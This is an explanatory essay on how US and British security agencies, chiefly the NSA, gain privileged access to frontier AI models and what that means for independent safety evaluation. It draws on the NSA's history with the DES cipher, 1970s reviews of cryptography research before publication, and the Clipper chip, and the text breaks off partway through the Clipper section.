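# Security agencies' special access to frontier AI models and what it does to safety oversight

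## Who gets access to AI models, and in what role

Government agencies in the United States and Britain test unreleased AI models, and some also use them. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had already told the US government and were keeping the methods secret. A day later, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked the leading AI companies to pause such work after it alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

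The companies wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. That may well be true, but almost nobody outside the companies and the government can check it.

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A state body has privileged access when it can obtain a model, a version of it, or findings about it that the public and independent researchers cannot. How much this matters depends on the kind of access and the job the body uses it for.

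### Forms of access

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports the remark and cautions that "access" may cover several different arrangements. Kosiba did not say which models the agency uses or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

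In the simplest arrangement, agency staff use an account to send requests to a model on the company's computers, as any customer does. This access is often not privileged. Federal offices, for example, got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, a month after the public. An account is enough for everyday work and for testing a model from the outside, but the company keeps control of the model and the agency can lose access. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between the company and the administration.

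When a copy of a model runs inside a government environment, agency staff can give it classified material and ask it questions they would not want the AI company to read. The company may then not know what the agency asked or found.

Pre-release access gives security agencies time to prepare. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes how AI companies learn what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse. An agency with an early copy can use that time to find software flaws and get them repaired, or to learn what capabilities to expect.

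A reduced-safeguard model is a version from which the developer has removed some or all of the refusals and filters. The ordinary version will refuse to plan a break-in to a network, and a tester who gets that refusal learns little about whether the model could have done it. Removing the safeguards lets the tester see the model's full capabilities, but it also gives anyone with access a better hacking tool than the version on sale.

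A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Whoever holds them can run the model without the company, retrain it, remove its safeguards and study its inner workings, and the company cannot easily get the weights back. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so privileged access is an issue only for closed models such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An agency does not necessarily hold the weights of a model installed in a government environment, since the company may keep control of the installation.

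An agency can also learn a great deal without using a model if it sees findings first, as the US government did when Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, described possible NSA rules that could require security clearances and a first look at findings. While only the finder and the agency know of a weakness, the agency can organise a repair or exploit the weakness.

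### Four roles

A state body can use a model, evaluate it, set standards for models or other technology, or act as a gatekeeper with a say in when a developer releases a model and to whom.

The NSA is a user of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Defense One, drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*, described the agency trying out Mythos on the defences of US military networks and assessing how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

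The main civilian evaluator in the US is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards, including widely used ones for cryptography. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced safeguards to test. Its British counterpart is the government's UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Ball and Frazier cite its finding that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours.

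Executive Order 14409 moved the NSA towards the role of gatekeeper in June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the NSA's director determines which models are covered frontier models, meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

In practice, the bodies' roles overlap. Evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's tests, and CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a *Washington Post* report from May cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

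It matters which body holds which role, because the roles can conflict. If a model under test discovers a flaw in a mail server that American hospitals and a foreign ministry both run, a defender wants the manufacturer to fix it today. An intelligence collector wants it left unpatched, so that it can be used to read the ministry's mail. Any patch that protects the hospitals will also protect the ministry. If the defender and the collector work for different bodies, they will argue and probably leave a written record, but if they work for the same one, its leaders can settle the matter in private. An outsider who later hears that the agency tested the model and found nothing alarming cannot tell whether that is true or whether the agency is keeping a flaw secret.

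This gets worse when an agency has other roles too. An agency that uses a model for its own hacking has a reason to keep quiet about the model's strongest hacking capabilities, and if it also has a say over release, it can delay everyone else's access. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and each role is legitimate on its own.

### The NSA's dual mission

The NSA both collects foreign intelligence by breaking into communications and protects US systems. On its website, it describes these as parts of a single discipline, cryptology, and says it also enables computer network operations. Its director also heads US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations on computer networks.

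The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) shows both sides of the NSA's mission. It contains written answers from Rudd, who now runs the agency. Asked about "ubiquitous encryption" as a problem for foreign intelligence, he wrote that the NSA plays a key role in meeting that "significant challenge". A senator later asked whether he agreed that forcing manufacturers to build in ways around encryption undermines security. Rudd replied that encryption is essential to the NSA's own protective work, but did not say whether he agreed.

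A serious argument for keeping the two missions in one agency is that people whose job is to break systems know how they fail. Rudd made a version of this argument when he credited the NSA's AI Security Center with combining expertise in AI research, cybersecurity and foreign intelligence to protect AI systems from attack.

The protective half is limited mainly to defence contractors and "national security systems", roughly the government's military, intelligence and classified networks. Rudd wrote that other private companies are primarily responsible for their own security, with the government sharing threat information where it can. In the example above, collecting intelligence on the foreign ministry is clearly part of the NSA's job, but protecting the hospitals is not one of its core duties.

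### What makes an evaluation independent

A developer or government makes a safety claim when it states that a model's risks are acceptable and offers evidence. Outsiders decide whether to believe the claim through independent evaluation, which is testing by a body that has no stake in the result, enough access to find problems, and the freedom to publish them.

Hardly anyone who tests frontier models has full access, no stake in the results and the freedom to publish them. A company's own testers can see everything, but their employer wants to sell the model. A university researcher with an ordinary account has no such stake and can publish freely, but sees only the finished product with its refusals in place.

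CAISI comes closer because it has good access and nothing to sell, although developers give that access voluntarily, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Its weak point is publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency on testing. In June 2026, a letter from Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) responded to reports that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings altogether. Budd, a Republican, called the NSA's expertise "critical" and wanted the two bodies to work together, but he asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because open findings help later researchers. If CAISI could not publish, it might test just as well as before, but outsiders would learn nothing from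 its tests.

The NSA may have the best access of all, and it has the largest stake, since its missions give it uses for what it finds. Much of its work in this area is classified evaluation, meaning testing whose methods, thresholds or results are state secrets. Its conclusions could be accurate, but they would not be independent in the sense above, and customers would learn little from a company telling them that "the NSA has looked at this."

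### The case for privileged access, and the worry

Some tests require secret information. To judge whether a model would help an attacker break into a military network, a tester has to know how the military defends it and what foreign hackers can already do. A fully public test would reveal some of this information.

Publishing a result can also help attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government early notice, consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings, while the government urged everyone to move to newer cryptography without the same weaknesses. But the two companies also called attempts to break cryptography best practice, since "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.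 These points support withholding a working method until people have had time to protect themselves, but they are a much weaker reason to hide who tested a model or by what rules.

The other argument is skill. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency that can both red-team top models (attack them to find their flaws) and handle a sudden crisis in encryption. The article relies mostly on unnamed sources. The claim looks too strong for red-teaming alone, since CAISI and, outside the US government, UK AISI also evaluate models, but it is far more plausible for code-breaking.

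Agencies might still get access to the models if they were refused a formal role. When the executive order was still a draft, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that without it the government would keep getting access through back channels, on terms set case by case. They conceded that a secret NSA benchmark gives officials a way "to pick winners and losers", but thought this drawback acceptable.

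Others worry that an agency which benefits from other people's security flaws gets to see those flaws first, tests models against a benchmark that outsiders can't inspect, influences who receives the models, and then asks the public to trust the result. Tech Policy Press criticised the combination of a classified benchmark and a final decision by the NSA's director. PBS quoted a critic who called so much discretion a "dangerous precedent" that would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service raises the more practical concern that federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models are a tempting target for thieves.

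### What the law allows

The NSA has no statutory power to license AI models. Congress has tasked the agency's AI Security Center with writing security guidance, including on protecting AI from theft by foreign states, and with promoting safe adoption of AI in national security systems. The director may add functions to the center, but this does not oblige private companies to ask permission. The director's binding security directives apply only to national security systems. Executive Order 14409 did not create a licensing power either, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

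Ball and Frazier doubt that existing law allows the president to compel vetting. The most likely legal basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the government prioritise defence contracts, encourage production of critical goods and gather information about industry. They think none of these powers is a good fit for forcing a company to hand over a model.

Whether the NSA regulates AI models in practice is a separate, empirical question. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of having the NSA assess their models, though the rest of the scheme is mostly voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, accuses President Trump of running "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". VandeHei, who is fairly supportive of the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models, likens it to "a secret regulatory regime".

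The events of 2026 are too recent, and too much about them is secret, to settle this alone. Cryptography offers a longer record. The NSA has dealt with companies and with the government's standards body over codes since the 1970s, and enough has come out since to compare what people said at the time with what they knew. Four questions apply to each of those episodes, and to the AI ones:

- What did the agency know? An agency that vouches for a product in ignorance of a flaw has made a mistake. One that knew has done something else.
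- What did it want? With a dual mission the answer can be a stronger product, a weaker one, or some of each.
- Who could check it? This means people who had the access and the skill, and who were free to say what they found.
- When did outsiders find out? A delay of a few months may give defenders time to act. After twenty years, people have long since built on whatever they were told.

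## The Data Encryption Standard and review of research before publication, 1973 to 1981

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a method of scrambling data that the US government adopted in 1977 to protect its unclassified computer records. Banks and other businesses also adopted it, and by the early 1990s it was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world. IBM designed it with help from the NSA, and for years neither would fully explain the NSA's role. Outsiders suspected the agency of weakening the cipher in two places, and they turned out to be right about one.

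Much of the inside account comes from the NSA itself. In the 1990s, NSA historian Thomas Johnson wrote a top-secret history of the Cold War years, and the agency has since declassified large parts of it.

### How IBM's cipher became the standard

The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, set standards for the government's computers. In 1973 it asked companies to propose an encryption method for unclassified data. The bureau had no cryptographers on its staff (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022, *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*). The NSA had the expertise but did not want its own design techniques to become public. The two agencies agreed that the NSA would evaluate the companies' proposals and would design a cipher itself only if none was good enough.

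The first call brought in few useful proposals. IBM had been working on a similar problem since 1971, when Lloyds Bank asked it to protect the messages between a cash machine and the bank's computer. Without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could record the message that authorises a payout and send it repeatedly. The IBM researcher Horst Feistel had invented a cipher called Lucifer, and a team under Walter Tuchman was adapting it for general use. When Howard Rosenblum, a senior NSA official, learned of the work, the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work on the design with its own staff. IBM submitted the result after a second call in August 1974. The bureau published the full specification for comment in March 1975, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*.

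NSA officials disagreed about helping IBM. Those on the interception side feared that a good public cipher would spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was listening in on the telephone calls of US officials and defence contractors on a large scale, which was a reason to improve protection at home. The officials who favoured protection won, and the debate turned to limiting the harm to interception. According to the NSA's historian, the question was whether a standard could resist everything short of a massive search through the keys, yet still be open to attack by someone with very sophisticated and expensive techniques. A single dominant cipher could also help interception, because it might drive out competitors that the NSA would otherwise have to break.

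So the agency wanted a cipher that was stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and it worked on both.

### The 56-bit key

A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros) that controls how a cipher scrambles a message. DES users all follow the same published procedure, so the secrecy of their messages depends on the key. An eavesdropper can always attempt a brute-force attack, trying one key after another until the message turns into readable text. The defence is to use a key long enough that there are too many possibilities to try, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

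IBM wanted a 64-bit key, and the NSA tried to persuade the company to accept 48 bits. They compromised on 56 bits, which gives 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possible keys.

Two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, argued in June 1977 that this was too few. They published a paper design for a $20 million machine that would recover one DES key a day, as the security researcher Richard Clayton recounts. Testing every key in a day means checking about 830 billion a second. No single processor of the time was nearly that fast, but a brute-force search is easy to divide among many chips, each testing its own share of the keys.

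At a workshop in August 1976, officials at the standards bureau estimated that a brute-force attack would take 17,000 years, but they assumed it would run on the bureau's existing machines, which no serious attacker would have used. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), most of the other participants who considered a purpose-built machine suggested that it would cost $10 million to $12 million, take 2 to 10 years to build, and then need between six months and ten years to try all the keys. One scientist thought that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try them all in a day.

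Even that scientist was too cautious about the cost. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) gave a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a key-search machine. Its partners were the companies Cryptography Research and Advanced Wireless Technologies, according to the builders' page *DES Key Search Project*. The machine cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed it would take about nine days to try all 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys, and on average it would find the right one in half that time. It solved a public challenge in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys.

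The bargaining over a few bits made an enormous difference to what such a machine could do:

| Key length | Whose preference | Number of keys | Time to try all of them at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | NSA | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | Compromise | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | IBM | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |

One defence of the compromise is that most of the scientists whom the Senate committee's staff consulted in 1977 and 1978 thought DES would be more than adequate for at least 5 to 10 years. No member of the public is known to have broken it by brute force in that time. But people go on using a standard long after its designers expect them to stop. Diffie (1998), in his foreword to the EFF's book about its machine, wrote that "cryptosystems have nine lives" and predicted that the money already spent on DES equipment would keep it in use for decades.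 An eavesdropper could also record encrypted messages and read them a decade later.

It is less clear how much the NSA itself gained from the shorter key. The historian writes that the agency wanted to leave an expensive attack possible, but doesn't say whether it ever built a machine to carry one out.

### The S-boxes

The other dispute concerned the cipher's eight S-boxes, lookup tables that each take in six bits and give out four. DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time, splitting each block into two halves and scrambling them in 16 rounds. In each round it mixes one half with part of the key, passes the result through the S-boxes, and combines the output with the other half.

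The rest of DES only moves bits around and adds them together, so without the S-boxes an attacker could work out the key with fairly simple algebra. A flaw in these tables could therefore ruin the whole cipher. Anyone could read the tables, but nobody outside IBM and the NSA knew why they contained those numbers. Participants at a workshop on the mathematics of DES discussed the "non-random structure of the S-boxes" as a potential weakness (NBS, 1977). The pattern was real, and one explanation was a backdoor, a hidden property that lets whoever knows its secret defeat a system's protection.

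IBM made the suspicion worse by refusing to share all of its design criteria. It said the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss publicly.

Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, provided an answer with differential cryptanalysis, a method they began work on in 1988 and published from about 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) is a book-length account of the method. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits, then studies how those differences change through the cipher.

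This helps because the key doesn't affect how the two messages differ. DES mixes in the key by flipping the message bits wherever the key has a one. Suppose four bits of one message are 0110 and the corresponding bits of the other are 0011, which differ in the second and fourth places. If the key bits there are 1010, the messages become 1100 and 1001, which still differ in the second and fourth places. Any other key would leave the same difference. The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to an S-box differ without knowing the inputs themselves.

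An S-box then changes the difference, and some output differences are more likely than others. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives the example of two inputs that differ in the pattern 110100. One output difference occurs for eight of the 32 such pairs, whereas an even spread over the 16 conceivable output differences would give two pairs for each. An attacker can combine likely changes over many rounds to predict how the two encrypted messages should differ. A pair that differs as predicted reveals information about the key.

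Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, revealed in 1994 that his team had known about this attack by 1974. They called it the "T attack" and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. One of their rules was that no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker's prediction has at most a one-in-four chance of holding at each S-box it passes through. Other rules made differences spread, so a prediction has to hold at an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round, or about 19 over 12 rounds. If the S-boxes are treated as independent, the chance of it holding at all of them is at most one in 4¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion.

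Biham and Shamir's best attack on the full cipher needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages, far fewer than the number of keys, and it attracted a lot of attention as a shortcut past brute force. But a machine that holds the secret key has to encrypt the chosen messages, whereas an attacker can test keys on their own computer. Coppersmith considered the attack infeasible for this reason, and brute force remained the practical threat.

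Coppersmith also said that IBM, after discussions with the NSA, had kept its design criteria secret because they would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. He was defending his own work and said he had strong opinions about it, but anyone can check that the tables, public since 1975, follow the rules he listed. Outsiders had already worked out several of those rules.

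Accounts agree less about who deserves the credit. The NSA's historian wrote that the agency worked closely with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes, the Senate committee found that the agency "indirectly assisted", and Coppersmith mentions only technical advice. In all three accounts, the NSA helped strengthen the cipher, or at least did not weaken it.

The secrecy did harm outside the United States. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL, and in 1988 the cryptographer Bert den Boer broke a short version of it by comparing related messages, an early form of differential cryptanalysis. Sean Murphy used differential cryptanalysis against a longer version in 1990. If IBM had published what it knew in the 1970s, NTT could have designed FEAL to resist the attack. But publication would also have made the NSA's interception work harder, which was the reason for the secrecy.

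### What the Senate inquiry told the public

In late 1977, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began a classified study of the NSA's part in DES. Its staff interviewed people at the NSA, the standards bureau and IBM, as well as scientists outside government, and published a four-page summary in April 1978.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the NSA "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way", and that IBM had invented the cipher and made all the important decisions. The committee also found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", and that IBM agreed this size was more than adequate for commercial use. The NSA had certified that, to the best of its knowledge, DES was free of statistical and mathematical weaknesses, and had recommended it to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds.

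The finding about the S-boxes has held up, since nothing published later has revealed a backdoor in them. The finding about the key was accurate but incomplete. The summary did not mention that the NSA had argued for a much shorter key, or that its staff had discussed leaving the cipher open to an expensive attack. The committee's classified study may have included both facts. If so, the people who could check the NSA's conduct were not free to publish the most important part of what they knew.

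Critics had been suspicious of both the short key and the S-boxes, which looked much the same from outside because the NSA had taken part in secret and would not say why. They could work out the danger of a short key because the cipher was public, and anyone could count the possible keys and estimate the cost of the chips needed to search them. Judging the S-boxes took knowledge that only IBM and the NSA had, so even an honest assurance about them did little to calm anyone. Outsiders learned of the attack that explained the S-boxes in about 1990, and IBM confirmed the explanation in 1994. The NSA's own account of why it had wanted a shorter key came later still.

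The NSA's secret help with DES was harmful in some ways and useful in others within the same few years, so this record does not prove that such help is usually one or the other.

### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

During the argument over DES, university researchers were making discoveries that the NSA would have preferred to keep secret. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a practical version, known as RSA after their initials.

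Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had found the main ideas several years earlier, and the NSA still regarded them as secret. The NSA had a chance to intervene when the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds basic research, showed it Rivest's grant application. According to the NSA's historian, the application was worded so generally that the NSA "did not spot the threat" and returned it without comment.

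In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that was about to hold a cryptography symposium at Cornell University. He warned that papers on cryptography might need government approval under the arms export rules, which treated encryption as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists soon found out that he worked for the NSA.

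The IEEE went ahead, and the government took no action against it. But the letter led Stanford's lawyers to tell a graduate student that the university might not pay to defend him if he were prosecuted, so his faculty adviser presented the paper for him (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*).

The Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own, and the NSA's historian agrees. But the historian adds that Meyer had already been pushing the idea inside the agency, which had "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". The letter therefore reflected what the NSA wanted, even though the agency had not sent it.

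The legal threat was also weaker than it looked. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House in a memorandum that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas. The memorandum was not binding, and the rules stayed in place.

The government had a firmer legal basis for stopping inventors. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret at a defence agency's request. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described its principles to anyone but federal agents. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the order included no justification, end date or instructions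 for appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who planned to sell a cheap voice scrambler also received an order. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order that June and the engineers' in October.

An internal NSA article from 1996 describes how the agency reached its decision on the scrambler. The NSA released the article in 2021, more than 11 years after someone requested it. A reader quotes the passage in the comments on *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021). Neither the research directorate nor the one responsible for protecting US communications thought the device should be secret. Rosenblum, who had earlier spotted IBM's cipher, said the underlying technology was so widely known that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate disagreed. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, chose to "err on the side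 of national security" and asked for the order.

Two NSA directorates had told the director that secrecy made no sense. The engineers in Seattle could have used that in their defence, but had no way of knowing it.

### Admiral Inman's appeal

Inman had taken over the NSA in July 1977, within days of Meyer's letter. His senior staff told him he could do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation from companies and universities. The argument for doing nothing was that any public dispute might prompt foreign governments to buy better encryption.

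He tried Congress first. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could hold back sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison terms for anyone who disobeyed. The bill failed. President Carter favored less NSA control and had given the Commerce Department responsibility for encryption outside national security. The NSA then fought to get that responsibility back.

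Congress was divided too. A House subcommittee held hearings on the NSA's interference in academic research. Its parent committee, the House Committee on Government Operations (1980), published a long report on invention secrecy and public cryptography. Inman objected to a draft of the report and complained to the chairman of the House intelligence committee, who told his colleague on Government Operations to clear such matters with him. This gave the NSA an ally in Congress against one of the few bodies investigating it in public.

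Inman had more success in person. On a visit to Berkeley, he made no progress with hostile professors for an hour, until the vice chancellor asked them to suppose that Inman was telling the truth and consider what they would do about it. The conversation then turned to possible compromises. Early in 1979, Inman gave what the NSA's historian calls the first public speech by a director of the agency. He warned that uncontrolled publication of cryptographic research could seriously harm the country, and admitted that the NSA would not be in business if it did not sometimes break codes. He said the government might need to restrict the most sensitive work, but he wanted to talk first.

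He later thought he had worried too much. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him telling Stanford's alumni magazine that, looking back, he would have been more interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

### Voluntary review before publication

After Inman's appeal, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with money from the NSF. The group's nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

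The group first considered compulsory prepublication review, in which every researcher would have to show cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. It rejected this, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of its members had sought a security clearance for the task, so they had to take the NSA's account of the danger largely on trust. They agreed, as a working assumption, that some restraint was needed.

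In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any request for changes, cuts or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. They could also ignore the process and publish. The NSA was asking to see results before the public did, much as it considered doing with AI companies' findings in 2026, but without the power to insist.

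Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could clearly separate basic research from knowledge useful for attacking a real code, that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the report to support government controls. Hellman, who had spent years attacking the NSA's role in DES, voted in favour. According to the NSA's historian, Inman had lobbied Hellman privately, and Hellman had come to accept that the work raised a national security concern.

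Davida's concern about compulsion was reasonable, because researchers who needed federal money already had less choice. In 1980 the NSA reviewed grant proposals from Adleman and Rivest and told the NSF that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. The NSF funded Adleman anyway, but required him to submit any potentially classifiable results and to wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT objected to similar terms for Rivest and negotiated different ones. Pierce mentions another researcher who turned down an NSF grant because of fears of NSA control.

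Accounts conflict on how much researchers used the voluntary scheme. According to Wallerstein, it had handled about 46 papers by 1982, and the NSA had concerns about only two, which it settled to the authors' satisfaction. The agency's historian wrote that reviewers asked for very few changes and that the NSA helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted from a patent application. But in 1984 Pierce called the scheme a failure and quoted the journalist James Bamford's verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it.

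Wallerstein's figure makes Bamford's verdict look exaggerated, at least for the early period. Cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a sizeable share. Some of the 46 may have come from places like MIT, which already routinely sent its cryptography results to the NSA. The low number of objections could mean that the NSA was restrained, that little published research threatened it, or that people with the most sensitive results did not send them in.

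The scheme faded because neither side had much reason to continue it. Researchers gained little from it beyond goodwill, and many saw it as censorship. The NSA worried about a "blockbuster" paper, one with a discovery so important that publishing it would do serious damage. Voluntary review could not stop an author who refused to take part. And because papers went to the journal and the agency at the same time, outside referees might already have a blockbuster when the NSA first read it. The arrangement also became less useful as the field changed. It suited a few dozen people who mostly knew one another, but as companies hired cryptographers and the field grew, an informal understanding with a handful of professors covered less and less of it.

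The National Academy of Sciences, for which Wallerstein wrote his account, raised a broader objection in a 1982 review. The review concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific work and eventually weaken American technology and security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The NSA partly met this objection with its grants programme for unclassified cryptography research. The programme made its first award in the 1982 financial year, and Hellman was among the first to apply.

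## The Clipper chip and expert review behind closed doors, 1987 to 1998

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that let investigators read what its users sent. The NSA had designed it around a secret cipher. At the government's request, five outside experts examined the cipher and concluded that it was strong, and later work supports that conclusion. But about a year after the announcement, a researcher who had never seen the cipher found a way to use it that kept the government from reading the messages.

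The Clipper chip came out of a long argument over whether the NSA or a civilian body should set security standards for everyday government and business use.

### Congress gives the job to NIST

In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that let the NSA's director review and approve all security standards for information systems, including those of the civilian standards bureau. According to *Communications Privacy* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, the NSA announced in 1985 that after 1987 it would not endorse new products using DES, and that it wanted industry to switch to a secret algorithm it controlled. A bankers' representative told Congress that the NSA might end up controlling banks' keys, and that banks could not use a secret American cipher internationally. The NSA offered to help chip makers develop drop-in replacements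 for their DES chips, but none were interested.

Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987 partly to settle which agency was responsible for protecting sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers. The act gave the job to the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST, which could take technical advice from the NSA where appropriate. The president could overrule a standard but could not delegate that power, and had to notify two congressional committees and publish a notice when using it.

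In March 1989 the directors of NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how they would carry out the act. NIST agreed to ask for the NSA's help on all matters involving cryptographic algorithms. A working group with three members from each agency would review new security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could appeal to the secretaries of commerce and defence, and the dispute could then go to the president through the National Security Council. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was resolved.

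Six weeks later the auditors criticised the memorandum at a House hearing. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, objected that the NSA could now get a standard changed or stopped before Congress had to be told about it. He said the agency had kept "an influence the act was designed to diminish". NIST replied that the reviews covered only proposals for new research. Socolar thought this still let the NSA delay a project for a long time, though he allowed that NIST might be firmer in practice than the wording suggested.

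Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar view five years later in *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994). Officials at both agencies told the office that the concerns were "misperceptions", and pointed out that no president had ever used the formal power to overrule a standard. That is weak evidence, because the NSA could stop a project long before it became a standard. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, argued more convincingly that if the agency waited for NIST to announce a proposal before objecting, the technology would already be public.

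NIST memoranda read by the auditors show how the arrangement worked. In 1989 NIST wanted to publish a standard for generating unpredictable DES keys. The NSA disapproved and did not help, so NIST dropped the project. According to one memorandum, the NSA's chief concern was that the standard would give the private sector better security. NIST also wanted a standard for public-key cryptography, and its members of the working group preferred RSA, which can both sign messages and exchange secret keys. The NSA left RSA off its list of candidates and supplied an algorithm that could only sign messages.

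An NSA official said these papers gave an incomplete picture of the discussions, and GAO did not judge whether the NSA's security concerns were justified. But NIST was in a poor position to argue with the NSA. It had fewer than 40 people working on computer security, and one of its representatives told GAO that NIST could not develop and evaluate cryptographic algorithms without help.

### How the Clipper chip worked

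In key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of an encryption key so that someone else can later use it to decrypt messages. The NSA proposed a key-escrow system to NIST in 1990. NIST rejected it because it wanted a public algorithm that people could run as software, and the NSA's was secret and had to stay inside a chip. In April 1993 President Clinton directed NIST to write a standard for the NSA's system anyway. The government did not ask for public comments until June, more than three years after the NSA had started work.

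In 1992 AT&T announced a device, priced at more than $1,000, that would encrypt ordinary phone calls with DES, and the government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the NSA "hurriedly" drew up the escrow plan in response, but the auditors' dates suggest that the agency already had a plan and brought it forward. AT&T agreed to replace DES with Clipper and recalled the DES version, and the government promised to buy a large number of the phones.

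Other companies had a reason to follow. Under the arms export rules they needed a special licence to sell strong encryption abroad, but the government would let them export Clipper products freely.

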